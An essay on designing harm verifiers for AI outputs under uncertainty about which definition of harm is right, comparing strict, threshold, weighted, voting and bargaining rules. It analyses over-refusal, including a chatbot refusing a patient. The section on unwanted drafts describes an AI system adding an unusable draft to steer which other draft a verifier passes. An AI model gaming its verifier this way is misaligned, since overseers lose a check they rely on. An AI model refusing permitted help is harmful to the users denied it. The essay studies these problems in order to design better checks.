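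If nothing changes the credences, the designer's initial judgements determine which definitions stay in the set. The guarantee then becomes simpler, because a definition with a credence of at least α always stays in. Provided the designer's credences are reasonable, the chance that the right definition was dropped is the total credence of the dropped ones. With the five credences above and α at 0.05, that chance is 5%. If the right definition is among the three that remain, and each wrong one independently blocks 5% of acceptable outputs, dropping the last two reduces over-blocking from 18.5% to 9.8%.

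A short list of serious candidates benefits much less. If ten definitions each have a credence of 0.1, an α below 0.005 keeps them all, and the strict rule blocks as much as before. Raising α to 0.2 would keep five and drop five, but the choice of which five would be arbitrary because their credences are equal.

The result also depends on how the designer counts definitions, which doesn't matter under the strict rule alone. When α is 0.005, the method keeps a definition with a credence of 0.04. If the designer splits it into ten slightly different versions with a credence of 0.004 each, and the other definitions are more credible, the method drops all ten. Designers would need to group close variants before applying the cut-off.

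### What blocking costs

The share of outputs blocked is an incomplete measure of over-blocking because it also matters which answers are left. Blocking 40% of acceptable answers matters little if equally good ones remain, but blocking 1% could be serious if that includes the only answer that would help.

In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021) define the "price of morality", which measures how much value a system loses by satisfying an ethical requirement. It is the largest difference in value, from any state the system could be in, between the best policy for the task without the requirement and the best policy that satisfies it.

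The table shows how much value a simulated self-driving car lost on three journeys when its policy was restricted, as a percentage of the unrestricted policy's value. Value depended on travel time.

| Requirement | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drive above the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
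| Imitate cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The second requirement comes from an ethical theory based on a list of forbidden states, and the third from one based on the example of virtuous drivers. A car that imitates the cautious drivers never enters a forbidden state, so adding the second requirement to the third would not reduce performance further. By contrast, avoiding highways and crowded places greatly increases the performance loss on the second journey. Another ethical framework allowed the car to neglect its duties up to a limit, and tripling that limit reduced the performance loss on the first journey from 16.07% to 7.91%.

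Svegliato and colleagues suggest resolving conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several ethical frameworks at once, which is in effect the strict rule. The combined loss of benefit can be much larger than the losses under each framework alone suggest. Suppose three answers would benefit a user by 10, 10 and 1. D₁ rejects only the first answer and D₂ rejects only the second. Either definition alone still allows an answer worth 10, so the user loses nothing. Together they leave only the answer worth 1, a loss of 9. The share of outputs that several definitions block together can't exceed the sum of their separate shares, but the lost benefit has no similar limit.

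The price of morality also includes the loss from blocking outputs that really are harmful, which no designer should want to avoid. To measure the loss from over-blocking alone, the designer should compare the best output that the right definition accepts with the best output that the strict rule accepts. In the medical example, if the causal definition is right and the designer exempts refusals, the patient loses 0.2 in welfare by not getting answer A.

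### Whether caution is worth the cost

A designer who weighed these costs against the expected harm would often release outputs that the strict rule blocks. Suppose the only definition that flags an output has a credence of 0.01. The strict rule blocks the output regardless of how much harm or benefit is involved. Releasing it does harm h if that definition is right, and blocking it loses benefit b if the definition is wrong. If h and b are measured on the same scale, blocking has the better expected result only when 0.01h is greater than 0.99b, so the harm would have to be more than 99 times the benefit.

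A designer could defend the rule by arguing that doing harm is worse than withholding an equal benefit. The designer could also appeal to moral risk aversion, which gives the worst possible moral outcomes more weight than their probability would justify.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, supports a limited form of caution, arguing that safety should take priority if an AI system's moral principles recommend something dangerous to people. One of his reasons is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse human extinction. He also argues that people should doubt whether a system that claims to act morally has the right principles and applies them correctly, and that if there are no moral truths, people still have a practical interest in protecting humanity's future.

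The argument from reversibility applies to a verifier in some cases. If the verifier wrongly blocks the design of a new protein, the laboratory can appeal and run the experiment next month. But a delay can also do permanent damage, such as when a patient's health declines while a chatbot refuses to answer. Risk aversion doesn't clearly favour blocking in that case, because refusing could be the worse moral mistake.

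D'Alessandro gives safety priority only when the risk of catastrophe is great enough, and he describes a safe system as one that does no undue harm. He doubts that a system forbidden to do any harm could act at all, because every action influences many later events, some of which will probably hurt someone.

Restricting the strict rule to catastrophes would also reduce over-blocking, because rival definitions conflict less over them. Someone who dies in an engineered pandemic is worse off than before, worse off than without the pandemic, and below any plausible default. Most of the disagreements described so far are about smaller matters, such as medical advice or savings accounts, where blocking may do as much harm as it prevents. Over-blocking could still be high near catastrophic risks. When a model refuses to help design a binder for a harmless human protein, the cause is probably that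 the model or a filter around it wrongly predicted what the request could lead to, not that the model has an unusual definition of harm. Dropping definitions from the list won't correct that error.

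## Weighing the definitions by credence

The weighted rule can stop an improbable definition from blocking an output on its own. With yes-or-no verdicts, an output's score is the total credence of the definitions under which it is harmful, and the output passes if its score is at most λ.

In the medical example, suppose the designer's credences are 0.5 in the counterfactual definition, 0.2 in the temporal one and 0.3 in the causal one, and λ is 0.25.

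| Definition | Credence | Refusal | Answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | harmless | harmless |
| Temporal | 0.2 | harmful | harmful |
| Causal | 0.3 | harmful | harmless |
| **Score** | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Answer A passes and the refusal fails, so the patient gets her answer. The strict rule rejected both.

If λ is below the smallest credence, which is 0.2 here, a single objection is enough to block an output, and the weighted rule is the same as the strict rule. Raising λ to 0.25 has the same effect as removing the temporal definition from the strict rule. The counterfactual and causal definitions can each still block an output alone, but the temporal definition's credence is too low to do so, and if either of the others objects, the output fails anyway. At λ = 0.4, the causal definition can't block an output alone either, but it can together with the temporal one. At 0.5, even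 the refusal passes.

A definition's influence isn't proportional to its credence. Suppose three definitions have credences of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, and the limit λ is 0.5. None can block an output alone, but any two can, so the definition with a credence of 0.05 has as much influence as each of the others. Before choosing a limit, a designer should list which groups of definitions could block an output.

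### What a passing score means

If exactly one candidate definition is right, answer A's score is a 20% credence that the answer is harmful, which differs from a 20% risk of an accident. If a million patients each faced an independent 20% risk of injury, about 200,000 would be injured. But if the designer sends a million answers like A, they should be 80% confident that none is harmful and 20% confident that all are, and sending more would not reduce this uncertainty.

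The weighted rule can reduce over-blocking a lot. If one of ten definitions is right and the other nine each independently flag 5% of acceptable outputs, the strict rule blocks 37% of those outputs. If each definition has a credence of 0.1 and λ is 0.1, the weighted rule blocks an output only when at least two definitions flag it, so it blocks 7% of acceptable outputs.

The weighted rule now lets some harmful outputs pass. When the right definition flags an output, the verifier blocks it only if at least one other definition also flags it. If each of the other nine independently flags half of the real harms, the verifier still blocks more than 99% of them. But if the right definition is unusual, and the others flag real harms no more often than acceptable outputs, 63% of the harmful outputs pass. The weighted rule gives the least protection against harms that only one unpopular definition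 covers.

### A robot that wasn't sure of its instructions

Roboticists have tested several ways of acting on uncertain specifications. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2020) consider a robot that learns a task by watching people. If a teacher always sets out the dishes before the cutlery, the order may be a rule or a coincidence. The robot therefore learns a probability distribution over possible specifications. Each is written as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen always, eventually or before something else.

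Whether a plan satisfies one formula is well defined, but Shah and colleagues point out that there is no single meaning of satisfying a distribution over formulas. They propose four criteria:

- **Most likely.** The robot satisfies the most probable formula and ignores the rest.
- **Maximum coverage.** It satisfies as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret.** A plan gains each satisfied formula's probability and loses each violated formula's probability. The robot looks for the plan with the highest total.
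- **Chance constrained.** The designer chooses a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The robot keeps the most probable formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, then scores plans on those formulas as in minimum regret.

Minimum regret uses the same sum as the weighted rule. If s is the total credence of the violated definitions, a plan's total is (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s, so the plan with the lowest s is best. Answer A would score 0.6 and the refusal would score 0.

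The criteria can lead to opposite behaviour. In a small example from Shah and colleagues, a robot could satisfy two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, or a third with a probability of 0.8, but not all three. It satisfied the two improbable formulas under maximum coverage and the probable one under minimum regret. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when the robot has inferred them from demonstrations. They suggest the other two criteria mainly for saving computation when a few formulas are much more likely than the rest.

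Shah and colleagues' larger test was setting a dinner table with eight objects. The dinner plate, small plate and bowl were stacked, so they had to be placed in that order, which left 6,720 valid orders. The robot had inferred a distribution over 25 formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth most likely. Shah and colleagues trained policies under three of the criteria, with two values of δ for the chance-constrained one, and ran each policy 20,000 times in simulation.

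| Criterion | Formulas used | Violations | Distinct orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints. The robot that relied on it failed about half the time, roughly as often as if it had placed two of the objects in random order. The results were similar on a real robot arm, where this policy failed in 8 of 20 runs and the others never failed.

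With δ at 0.3, the robot kept only three formulas and discarded the true one, but it still made only 13 mistakes. Together, the three must have covered nearly everything that mattered in the true formula. Randomness in the training or the policies might explain the small differences between 3, 5 and 13 mistakes.

With more formulas, the robot used fewer of the valid orders. Under minimum regret, it used at most 29% of them. This hardly matters when setting a dinner table, but it resembles over-blocking, because the robot avoided many orders that the true specification allowed. Planning also took more computation, because the robot had to track 3,025 possible states of progress through the 25 formulas, compared with 449 for four formulas and 193 for one.

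Shah and colleagues could count violations because they knew the true specification, but nobody can score rival definitions of harm this way. The test still shows how a designer can go wrong by relying on the most credible specification when it omits something that less credible ones include.

### Following only the favourite definition

Moral philosophers call the equivalent of the most-likely criterion My Favourite Theory. On this view, an option is a conscientious choice if it is permitted by a theory that the person finds at least as credible as any other. Johan Gustafsson developed versions of the view with Torpman in 2014, but rejects it in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* (2022).

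Many people deal with moral doubt in the way this view describes. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. The view also avoids comparing amounts of value between theories, which Gustafsson thinks usually requires an arbitrary exchange rate. A verifier that followed it would check outputs against only one definition. In the medical example, that would be the counterfactual definition, so both outputs would pass. The weighted rule has the same effect when λ is 0.5 and one definition has a credence above 0.5, because the other definitions' combined credence is then below 0.5.

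The table-setting test is evidence against this approach, but it covers only one distribution. If the most likely formula had also been the most restrictive, the robot would have tried to satisfy it under any of the four criteria.

Gustafsson's objection doesn't depend on the favourite being wrong. Suppose you think theories T₁ and T₂ are equally likely. You know that a new argument will soon raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, but you don't know which. If the argument favours T₁, you will have to choose between these options:

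| | Value by T₁ | Value by T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 |
| Down | 4 | 4 |

If the argument favours T₂, you will face the same choice with the two columns swapped. Under My Favourite Theory, you should go up in either case, because that option is worth 5 by your favourite theory and the other is worth 4. But if T₁ is true, there is only a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so going up has an expected value, by T₁, of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, the same is true of T₂. Going down would give you 4 either way, so the plan of going up is worse by both theories.

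Gustafsson extends the argument to My Favourite Option, the view that people should do whatever is most likely to be right. This is a problem for the closely related weighted rule on verdicts. Suppose each theory counts the worse of two options as harmful. After the new argument, going up scores 0.4 and going down scores 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the verifier would pass "up" and block "down" every time, because a loss of 1 according to the favourite theory counts as a full verdict of harm, and a loss of 3 according to the other theory counts as no more than that. The verifier could avoid this mistake only by weighing amounts of harm, which requires a common scale.

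### When every step passes but the plan fails

Many AI systems act in several steps, and a verifier might approve each step separately. Suppose three definitions are equally credible. Under D₁ only step a is harmful, under D₂ only step b is, and under D₃ neither is. Suppose also that a plan is harmful under a definition if any of its steps is, and that λ is 0.5.

| | Step a | Step b | Plan with both steps |
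|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| D₂ | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| D₃ | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| **Score** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Result** | pass | pass | fail |

The verifier passes both steps but rejects the plan made up of them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma. It comes from a problem in legal theory about courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two of three judges think there was a valid contract, and two think the defendant did what such a contract would forbid, but only one thinks both. The defendant is therefore liable if the court votes on each issue separately, but not if it votes directly on liability. List and Pettit note that the same conflict can arise when the premises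 are joined by "or", as they are when either of two steps would make a plan harmful.

The outcome can be worse. In another of their examples, three employees are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the equipment works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so a majority accepts each claim but nobody supports giving up the pay rise. An AI system's plan could likewise have three steps, each harmful under a different one of three definitions. Every step would score 1/3 and pass, but by the end the system would have done harm whichever definition was right.

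These examples illustrate a general theorem. According to a companion article, List and Pettit's *Aggregating sets of judgments* (2004), no procedure that meets certain minimal conditions always combines people's judgements into a consistent set. *Judgment aggregation by quota rules* (2007) derives the voting thresholds that guarantee various kinds of consistency.

Under the weighted rule, a step passes only if every definition that counts it as harmful has a credence of at most λ. Definitions with credences this low are minor definitions. If the credences of all the minor definitions add up to λ or less, a plan made of passing steps will always pass. If they add up to more than λ, the verifier could pass steps that are each harmful under one minor definition, then reject the whole plan.

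But when the minor definitions add up to λ or less, they can't block an output even together, while each of the other definitions can block one alone. The weighted rule is then the strict rule with a shorter list, as in the medical example with λ at 0.25. If λ is 0.4, the temporal and causal definitions are both minor and have a combined credence of 0.5, so the conflict can occur. A designer who wants definitions to outvote one another can't also assume that a plan is acceptable because each step was approved. Lowering λ makes conflicts less common but doesn't rule them out, as Gustafsson observes of supermajority voting.

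The credences are consistent. Each step has a one-in-three chance of being harmful, and the plan has a two-in-three chance because it is harmful if either step is. The contradiction appears only when the verifier turns "probably harmless" into "harmless" at each step. List and Pettit treat judgements as all-or-nothing and set credences aside as a separate subject. A certificate can avoid the contradiction by recording an output's score and the definitions under which the output is harmful.

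If the verifier can see the whole plan, it should score the plan. Otherwise, it can keep a list of every definition that classes any step so far as harmful, and stop the system before the listed definitions' combined credence goes above λ. In the example, step a would put D₁ on the list, and the verifier would then block step b because adding D₂ would raise the total to 2/3. If the system started with step b, the verifier would block step a instead. Blocking the second step could leave a job half finished, which may do more harm than either finishing it or never starting.

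### Where the credences come from

One way to choose credences is to ask experts. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined three language models they had trained to assess actions by utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based standards. They gave the three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found similar support for consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%). A designer could survey philosophers or lawyers about harm in the same way. The share of respondents who hold each view would be some evidence about which is right, but it wouldn't directly give a credence.

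The weight also has to fit what the verifier checks. Crowdworkers produced the utilitarian model's training data by rating how pleasant a situation was for the person in it. But utilitarians care about everyone an action affects, as Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge, so the weight of a theory with 32% support went to a model of something narrower. Similarly, a designer with a credence of 0.3 in the causal account as a whole shouldn't assign all 0.3 to a version with a default of 0.4 unless that is the only version she takes seriously.

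Credences can also come from observing people, as in the table-setting test. After 30 demonstrations, three wrong formulas still ranked above the true one, even though the people setting the table all had the same task. People judging harm may not even have the same definition in mind.

The weighted rule on verdicts tolerates a lot of error in the credences. With λ at 0.25, answer A passes as long as the temporal definition's credence is 0.25 or less. The refusal fails unless the counterfactual definition's credence is at least 0.75. Two designers could disagree a good deal about the credences and still agree on both results. A certificate could state these ranges so that readers with other credences could tell whether they would accept the output.

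### Splitting a definition into near-copies

Suppose the designer notices that "worse off than before" is ambiguous, and splits the temporal definition into two versions, one comparing the patient's condition with her condition a week ago and the other with her condition a month ago. Each version gets half of the original 0.2 credence. If answer A counts as harmful under both versions, its score is still 0.2. But if the patient is worse off than last week and better off than last month, the answer is harmful under only one version and its score is 0.1. With λ at 0.15, the original definition was enough to block the answer by itself, but neither version is. This is reasonable if the designer is unsure which version is right.

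Near-copies distort the result more when every definition automatically gets the same weight. With three definitions at 1/3 each and λ at 0.4, answer A scores 0.33 and passes. If someone adds two variants of the temporal test, each definition's weight falls to 0.2, the three temporal tests together have 0.6, and answer A fails, even though nobody has become more confident in the temporal account. To prevent this, the designer can assign a credence to each family of definitions and then divide it among the versions in that family.

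Following only the definition with the highest credence can give a different result when a definition is split into versions, even if its credence is divided correctly among them. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.4 in the counterfactual definition and 0.6 in the causal account, but is unsure whether the causal account's default should be 0.35, 0.4 or 0.45 and gives each version 0.2. The chatbot's refusal is harmful under all three versions, so it scores 0.6 under the weighted rule. But the counterfactual definition now has the highest credence, and the refusal is harmless under that definition.

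Gustafsson discusses a similar objection from William MacAskill. In MacAskill's case, someone is almost certain that benefits to worse-off people matter more, but doesn't know how much more. Her credence is split between many versions of this view, each less credible to her than utilitarianism. Under My Favourite Theory, she should act as a utilitarian, even when all the versions she finds credible recommend something else. Gustafsson doesn't think the objection succeeds. If the versions belong together, he argues, there must be a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. If they don't, the objection depends on adding up the credence behind each option, as My Favourite Option does, and that can lead a person to make cyclical choices.

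Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, are less of a danger for a verifier because it compares each output's score with a fixed limit instead of comparing outputs in pairs. But some definitions of harm depend on the available alternatives, so the verifier could still accept an output from one set of options and reject the same output from another.

### Credences that vary with the situation

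So far, each definition's credence has been the same for every output. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that a moral theory's weight should depend on the situation and on the option being assessed. They treat a theory's credence as the share of a population that favours it, and adjust that share to the circumstances.

In Szabo and Modgil's example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital has time to deal with only one of two rooms. One contains an unconscious patient. The other contains insulin that dozens of diabetics may need because the country is under a military blockade. Whether saving the insulin would save more lives depends on how long the blockade lasts, and the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to make a good prediction. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of theories that rely on such predictions when the robot assesses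 saving the insulin.

They prove that adjustments of this kind can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one option above another whenever every theory does. Their example has two theories. Act utilitarianism, with an initial credence of 0.6, judges each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism, with 0.4, follows rules where it has them and otherwise judges by consequences. Its rule in favour of saving lives covers the patient, so the robot's poor predictions don't affect how two-level utilitarianism assesses saving the patient. After the adjustment, the numbers are as follows.

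| | Insulin: value | Insulin: credence | Patient: value | Patient: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| **Weighted total** | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rate saving the insulin higher, but the robot saves the patient. This happens because most of the weight for saving the patient is on two-level utilitarianism, which gives both options higher values than the other theory does. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They think the reversal shows the limits of combining theories without regard to context, and they don't consider it a flaw.

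The proof requires theories that give graded values. With yes-or-no verdicts, no adjustment can reverse a unanimous judgement, because the credences for each output still add up to 1. An output that is harmful under every definition therefore scores 1, and one that is harmful under none scores 0.

A weaker kind of reversal is still possible. In the medical example, suppose the designer's adjusted credences in the counterfactual, temporal and causal definitions are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for answer A, but 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the refusal. Answer A then scores 0.4 and the refusal scores 0.2. With λ at 0.25, the verifier would block answer A and pass the refusal, even though the refusal is harmful under every definition that classifies answer A as harmful.

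A designer can prevent this by using the same credences for all the outputs that might answer a given request. This loses little in the robot's case, because the doubt about the blockade is factual. The world model can represent that doubt as a probability that the blockade will end soon, which lowers the expected benefit of saving the insulin without changing the credence in utilitarianism.

Some of the other factors Szabo and Modgil discuss aren't factual. One example is a rule against vehicles in a park, written by someone who didn't think of ambulances. Szabo and Modgil would give the rule less weight in an emergency. If a candidate definition of harm has a gap like this and the designer finds it before deployment, she can rewrite the definition to cover the emergency. The verifier can then use the same credences to evaluate both sending the ambulance and keeping it out.

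## Comparing amounts of harm across definitions

Yes-or-no verdicts treat a scratch and a death alike, so a rule that counts only verdicts can reject the safest option. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who has to decide how to use a medicine and is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Option A is extremely wrong if the chimpanzee's welfare matters and permissible if it doesn't, and option C is the reverse. Option B is slightly wrong either way. If only verdicts counted, B would be the worst choice because it is certain to be wrong. But if a slight wrong counts as 1 and an extreme wrong as 10, B has an expected wrong of 1, while A and C each have 5.

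MacAskill and colleagues think Susan should choose B, which also has the highest expected choiceworthiness. They defend treating moral doubt like factual doubt with the case of Sophie, who would never eat an animal that was a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different decision rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which they find bizarre.

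In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) question the casino analogy because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, while rival moral theories may have no shared scale. The calculation for Susan assumed a shared scale by giving an extreme wrong 10 points on both views. MacAskill and colleagues accept that each theory must give the size of the differences between options, and that those sizes must be comparable across theories. Adding up amounts of harm under different definitions requires the same kind of comparison.

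### A limit needs more than a ranking

Suppose the verifier in the medical example adds up amounts of harm instead of verdicts. The temporal amount is how far the patient's welfare falls below its present level of 0.6, and the causal amount is how far it falls below the default of 0.4. Neither output does counterfactual harm, because refusal is the baseline.

| Definition | Credence | Refusal | Answer A |
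|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Causal | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Weighted sum** | | 0.09 | 0.02 |

With a limit of 0.05, answer A passes and the refusal fails.

Now suppose the designer makes each point of temporal harm count ten times as much. The sums rise to 0.63 for the refusal and 0.20 for answer A. Answer A still has the lower sum, but it no longer passes. No change of units could reverse the ranking in this example, since answer A is not more harmful than the refusal under any definition.

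Changing the baseline from which a definition measures harm has a similar effect. Suppose the temporal definition compared the patient with the best health she has ever had, which was 1, instead of her present 0.6. The refusal would then do 0.7 of harm and answer A 0.5, and the sums would be 0.17 and 0.10. The gap between the sums would still be 0.07, so a system that only ranked the outputs would behave as before, but answer A would fail again.

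A system that picks the least harmful output needs only a shared unit. A verifier that compares one output with a limit also needs a shared zero. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, call these requirements unit comparison and zero comparison. The limit also depends on the unit. If the designer multiplied every amount by ten, she would have to raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.5 to get the same results. Only a limit of zero avoids the problem of units, because the weighted rule is then the same as the strict rule.

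### Whether "no harm" supplies the zero

Moral theories in general may have no natural zero. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) assume no privileged zero point for any theory and no privileged way of comparing units between theories. Zero points are easier to align for amounts of harm. The formulas of Richens and colleagues and of Beckers and colleagues never give a negative amount, and zero means that the output does no harm, so "harmless" is a plausible zero for every definition.

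The position of zero still depends on the baseline. If the counterfactual baseline were the best available answer, the refusal would do 0.2 of harm, and its weighted sum would rise from 0.09 to 0.19. But the designer has to choose baselines and defaults anyway, and those choices also set the zero. The exception is a definition that only determines which of two outputs is more harmful, which has no zero until someone decides where harm begins.

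Finding a common unit is a bigger problem. The three definitions in the example all measure the patient's welfare, but equal amounts of harm under them may not matter equally. A fall in welfare of 0.1 that nobody could have prevented may matter less than a shortfall of 0.1 from what a patient is entitled to expect. Other definitions, such as one that forbids deception, may not measure welfare at all.

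A designer could pick one harm that every definition recognises and give it the same amount under each, but the choice of that harm can decide the result. In an example adapted from Kaczmarek and colleagues, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and you can save only one group. You think two views are equally likely: Peter Singer's, on which every animal's life counts equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary's life is worth a quarter of a giraffe's. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume for concreteness that a giraffe's life is worth 1 on both views. Averaged across the views, the canaries' lives are then worth 12.5 in total and the giraffes' 10, so you should save the canaries. If you assume instead, with equal justification, that a canary's life is worth 1 on both views, the giraffes' lives are worth 25 and the canaries' 20, so you should save the giraffes.

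| | Save the giraffes | Save the canaries |
|---|---|---|
| Singer's view | 10 | 20 |
| Kagan's view, if a giraffe's life is worth 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Average with Singer's view | 10 | 12.5 |
| Kagan's view, if a canary's life is worth 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Average with Singer's view | 25 | 20 |

It is better to save the canaries if we assume the two views agree about the value of a giraffe, and better to save the giraffes if we assume they agree about the value of a canary. Nothing in either view shows which assumption is right.

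A designer can at least work out how much the unit matters. If we multiply the temporal amounts by k, answer A scores 0.02k and the refusal scores 0.06k + 0.03. With a limit of 0.05, answer A passes if k is at most 2.5, and the refusal fails if k is above 1/3. Anyone who thinks the exchange rate is between 1/3 and 2.5 can accept both results.

### Giving every theory an equal say

Some methods try to avoid comparing units. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) tests two of them on simulated trolley problems. A runaway trolley will hit X people, from 1 to 10, unless the agent reaches a switch in time and diverts it towards a single bystander. Switching scores −1 under both a utilitarian theory, which counts everyone who is hit, and a deontological theory, which counts only the harm that the agent causes. Doing nothing scores −X under the utilitarian theory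 and 0 under the deontological one.

Ecoffet and Lehman showed that expected choiceworthiness depends here on an arbitrary choice of scale. With equal credences, the agent should switch if X is more than 2. If the designer sets the deontological penalty for switching at −10 instead of −1, X has to be more than 11, so the agent never switches. They argue that neither penalty is more correct, because the deontological theory measures something other than numbers of people.

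Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it assigns. In their first method, Nash voting, every theory has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions. The program multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the action with the highest total. They trained a separate neural network to vote on behalf of each theory.

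The theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track, because each network had learned to cast all its votes for its preferred action even when little was at stake. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and the number of people in the second was unknown, the networks saved some votes in low-stakes cases, so the number of people had some effect.

Nash voting also failed to select compromises. In another version of the trolley problem, the agent could push a large man into the trolley's path, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. In that order, the options scored −1, −2 and −X under utilitarianism, and −4, −1 and 0 under deontology. If X is 10, diverting the trolley is close to the best option on both theories. Apart from minor artefacts, though, the agent always either pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had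 the higher credence.

The second method, variance voting, rescales the theories' scores instead of letting networks vote tactically. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have defended this method of comparing theories. For each theory, the program subtracts the average score from each option's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. It then adds up each option's rescaled scores, weighted by credence. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the change cancels out. Ecoffet and Lehman calculated the standard deviation across all the situations the agent meets, so a theory has more influence when its stakes are unusually high. Their agent responded to the number of people on the track, and it chose the compromise when the credences were close.

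But adding an option that neither theory favoured could change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent a "doomsday" button that would harm many people. The scores were as follows, taking X as 5.

| | Switch | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −5 | −300 |
| Deontological theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

In a simplified calculation for this one decision, adding the button changes the agent's choice for the worse. Suppose the credences are 0.6 in the utilitarian theory and 0.4 in the deontological one. Without the button, each theory's two scores are two standard deviations apart, so the agent follows the theory with the higher credence and switches. With the button, the utilitarian standard deviation is about 140, so the difference of 4 between switching and doing nothing is 0.03 standard deviations. The deontological standard deviation is about 4.5,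 so its difference of 1 is 0.22 standard deviations. The deontological difference is still larger after weighting by credence, so the agent does nothing and the trolley hits five people instead of one.

In the experiments, the button likewise changed the choice from switching to doing nothing over a range of credences and values of X, but it did not affect Nash voting. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once, in very simple environments, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how common they would be elsewhere.

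### How an unwanted draft could affect a certificate

A verifier that rescaled each definition's harm scores over the drafts it received would have the same weakness. Suppose an AI system submits several drafts, one of which recommends a lethal dose. That draft would never pass, but it would increase the spread of scores under the definitions that rated it worst, which would reduce those definitions' influence over the other drafts. The AI system could therefore change which of the other drafts came out best by adding an unusable one.

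The verifier could first discard any draft that is worse than another under every definition. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this fix doesn't work in every case, because a third theory that favoured doomsday would put doomsday back among the options, even if the theory had only a tiny credence.

Under variance voting, a score of zero also no longer means no harm. In the medical example, the refusal is one standard deviation above the average harm under the temporal and causal definitions, and answer A is one below. The counterfactual definition has no effect because it rates the two outputs equally. So the refusal scores 0.5 and answer A scores −0.5, and these scores would be the same if every harm were 100 times greater. Variance voting can therefore rank the two outputs, but a limit on their scores wouldn't limit the amount of harm.

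A designer could adapt the method by keeping "no harm" as the zero and dividing each definition's amounts by their standard deviation over a fixed reference set of outputs. An output's score would then no longer depend on the drafts submitted with it, and the verifier could compare the score with a limit. But the reference set would determine how much a point of harm under one definition counts relative to a point under another. If the set came mainly from a hospice, where patients' declines vary a lot, each point of temporal harm would count for less than if the set came from a sports clinic.

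### Bargaining between definitions

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat moral theories as parties to a negotiation. Let uᵢ be the value of an option by theory i, pᵢ the credence in that theory, and dᵢ its value for what happens if the negotiation fails, called the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution, which is different from Nash voting, is the option with the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ.

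The method excludes options that any theory rates below the disagreement point. Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every option's product by ten, and a constant added to those values cancels out when the disagreement point's value is subtracted. The theories therefore don't need to share a unit or a zero point.

It also allows for compromise. Suppose two equally credible theories each assign 1 to their own top option, 0 to the other's, and 0.7 to a third. If the disagreement point is 0 for both, the third option's product is 0.7, while a coin toss between the two top options scores 0.5. The third option wins as long as each theory has credence of at least 0.3.

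With only two options and two opposed theories, there may be no compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory, the solution is a lottery in which the option each theory ranks highest has a probability equal to the credence in that theory. A verifier that issued certificates by lottery would be hard to trust. Ecoffet and Lehman object to random choice because it will eventually select an option that is wrong according to almost every theory.

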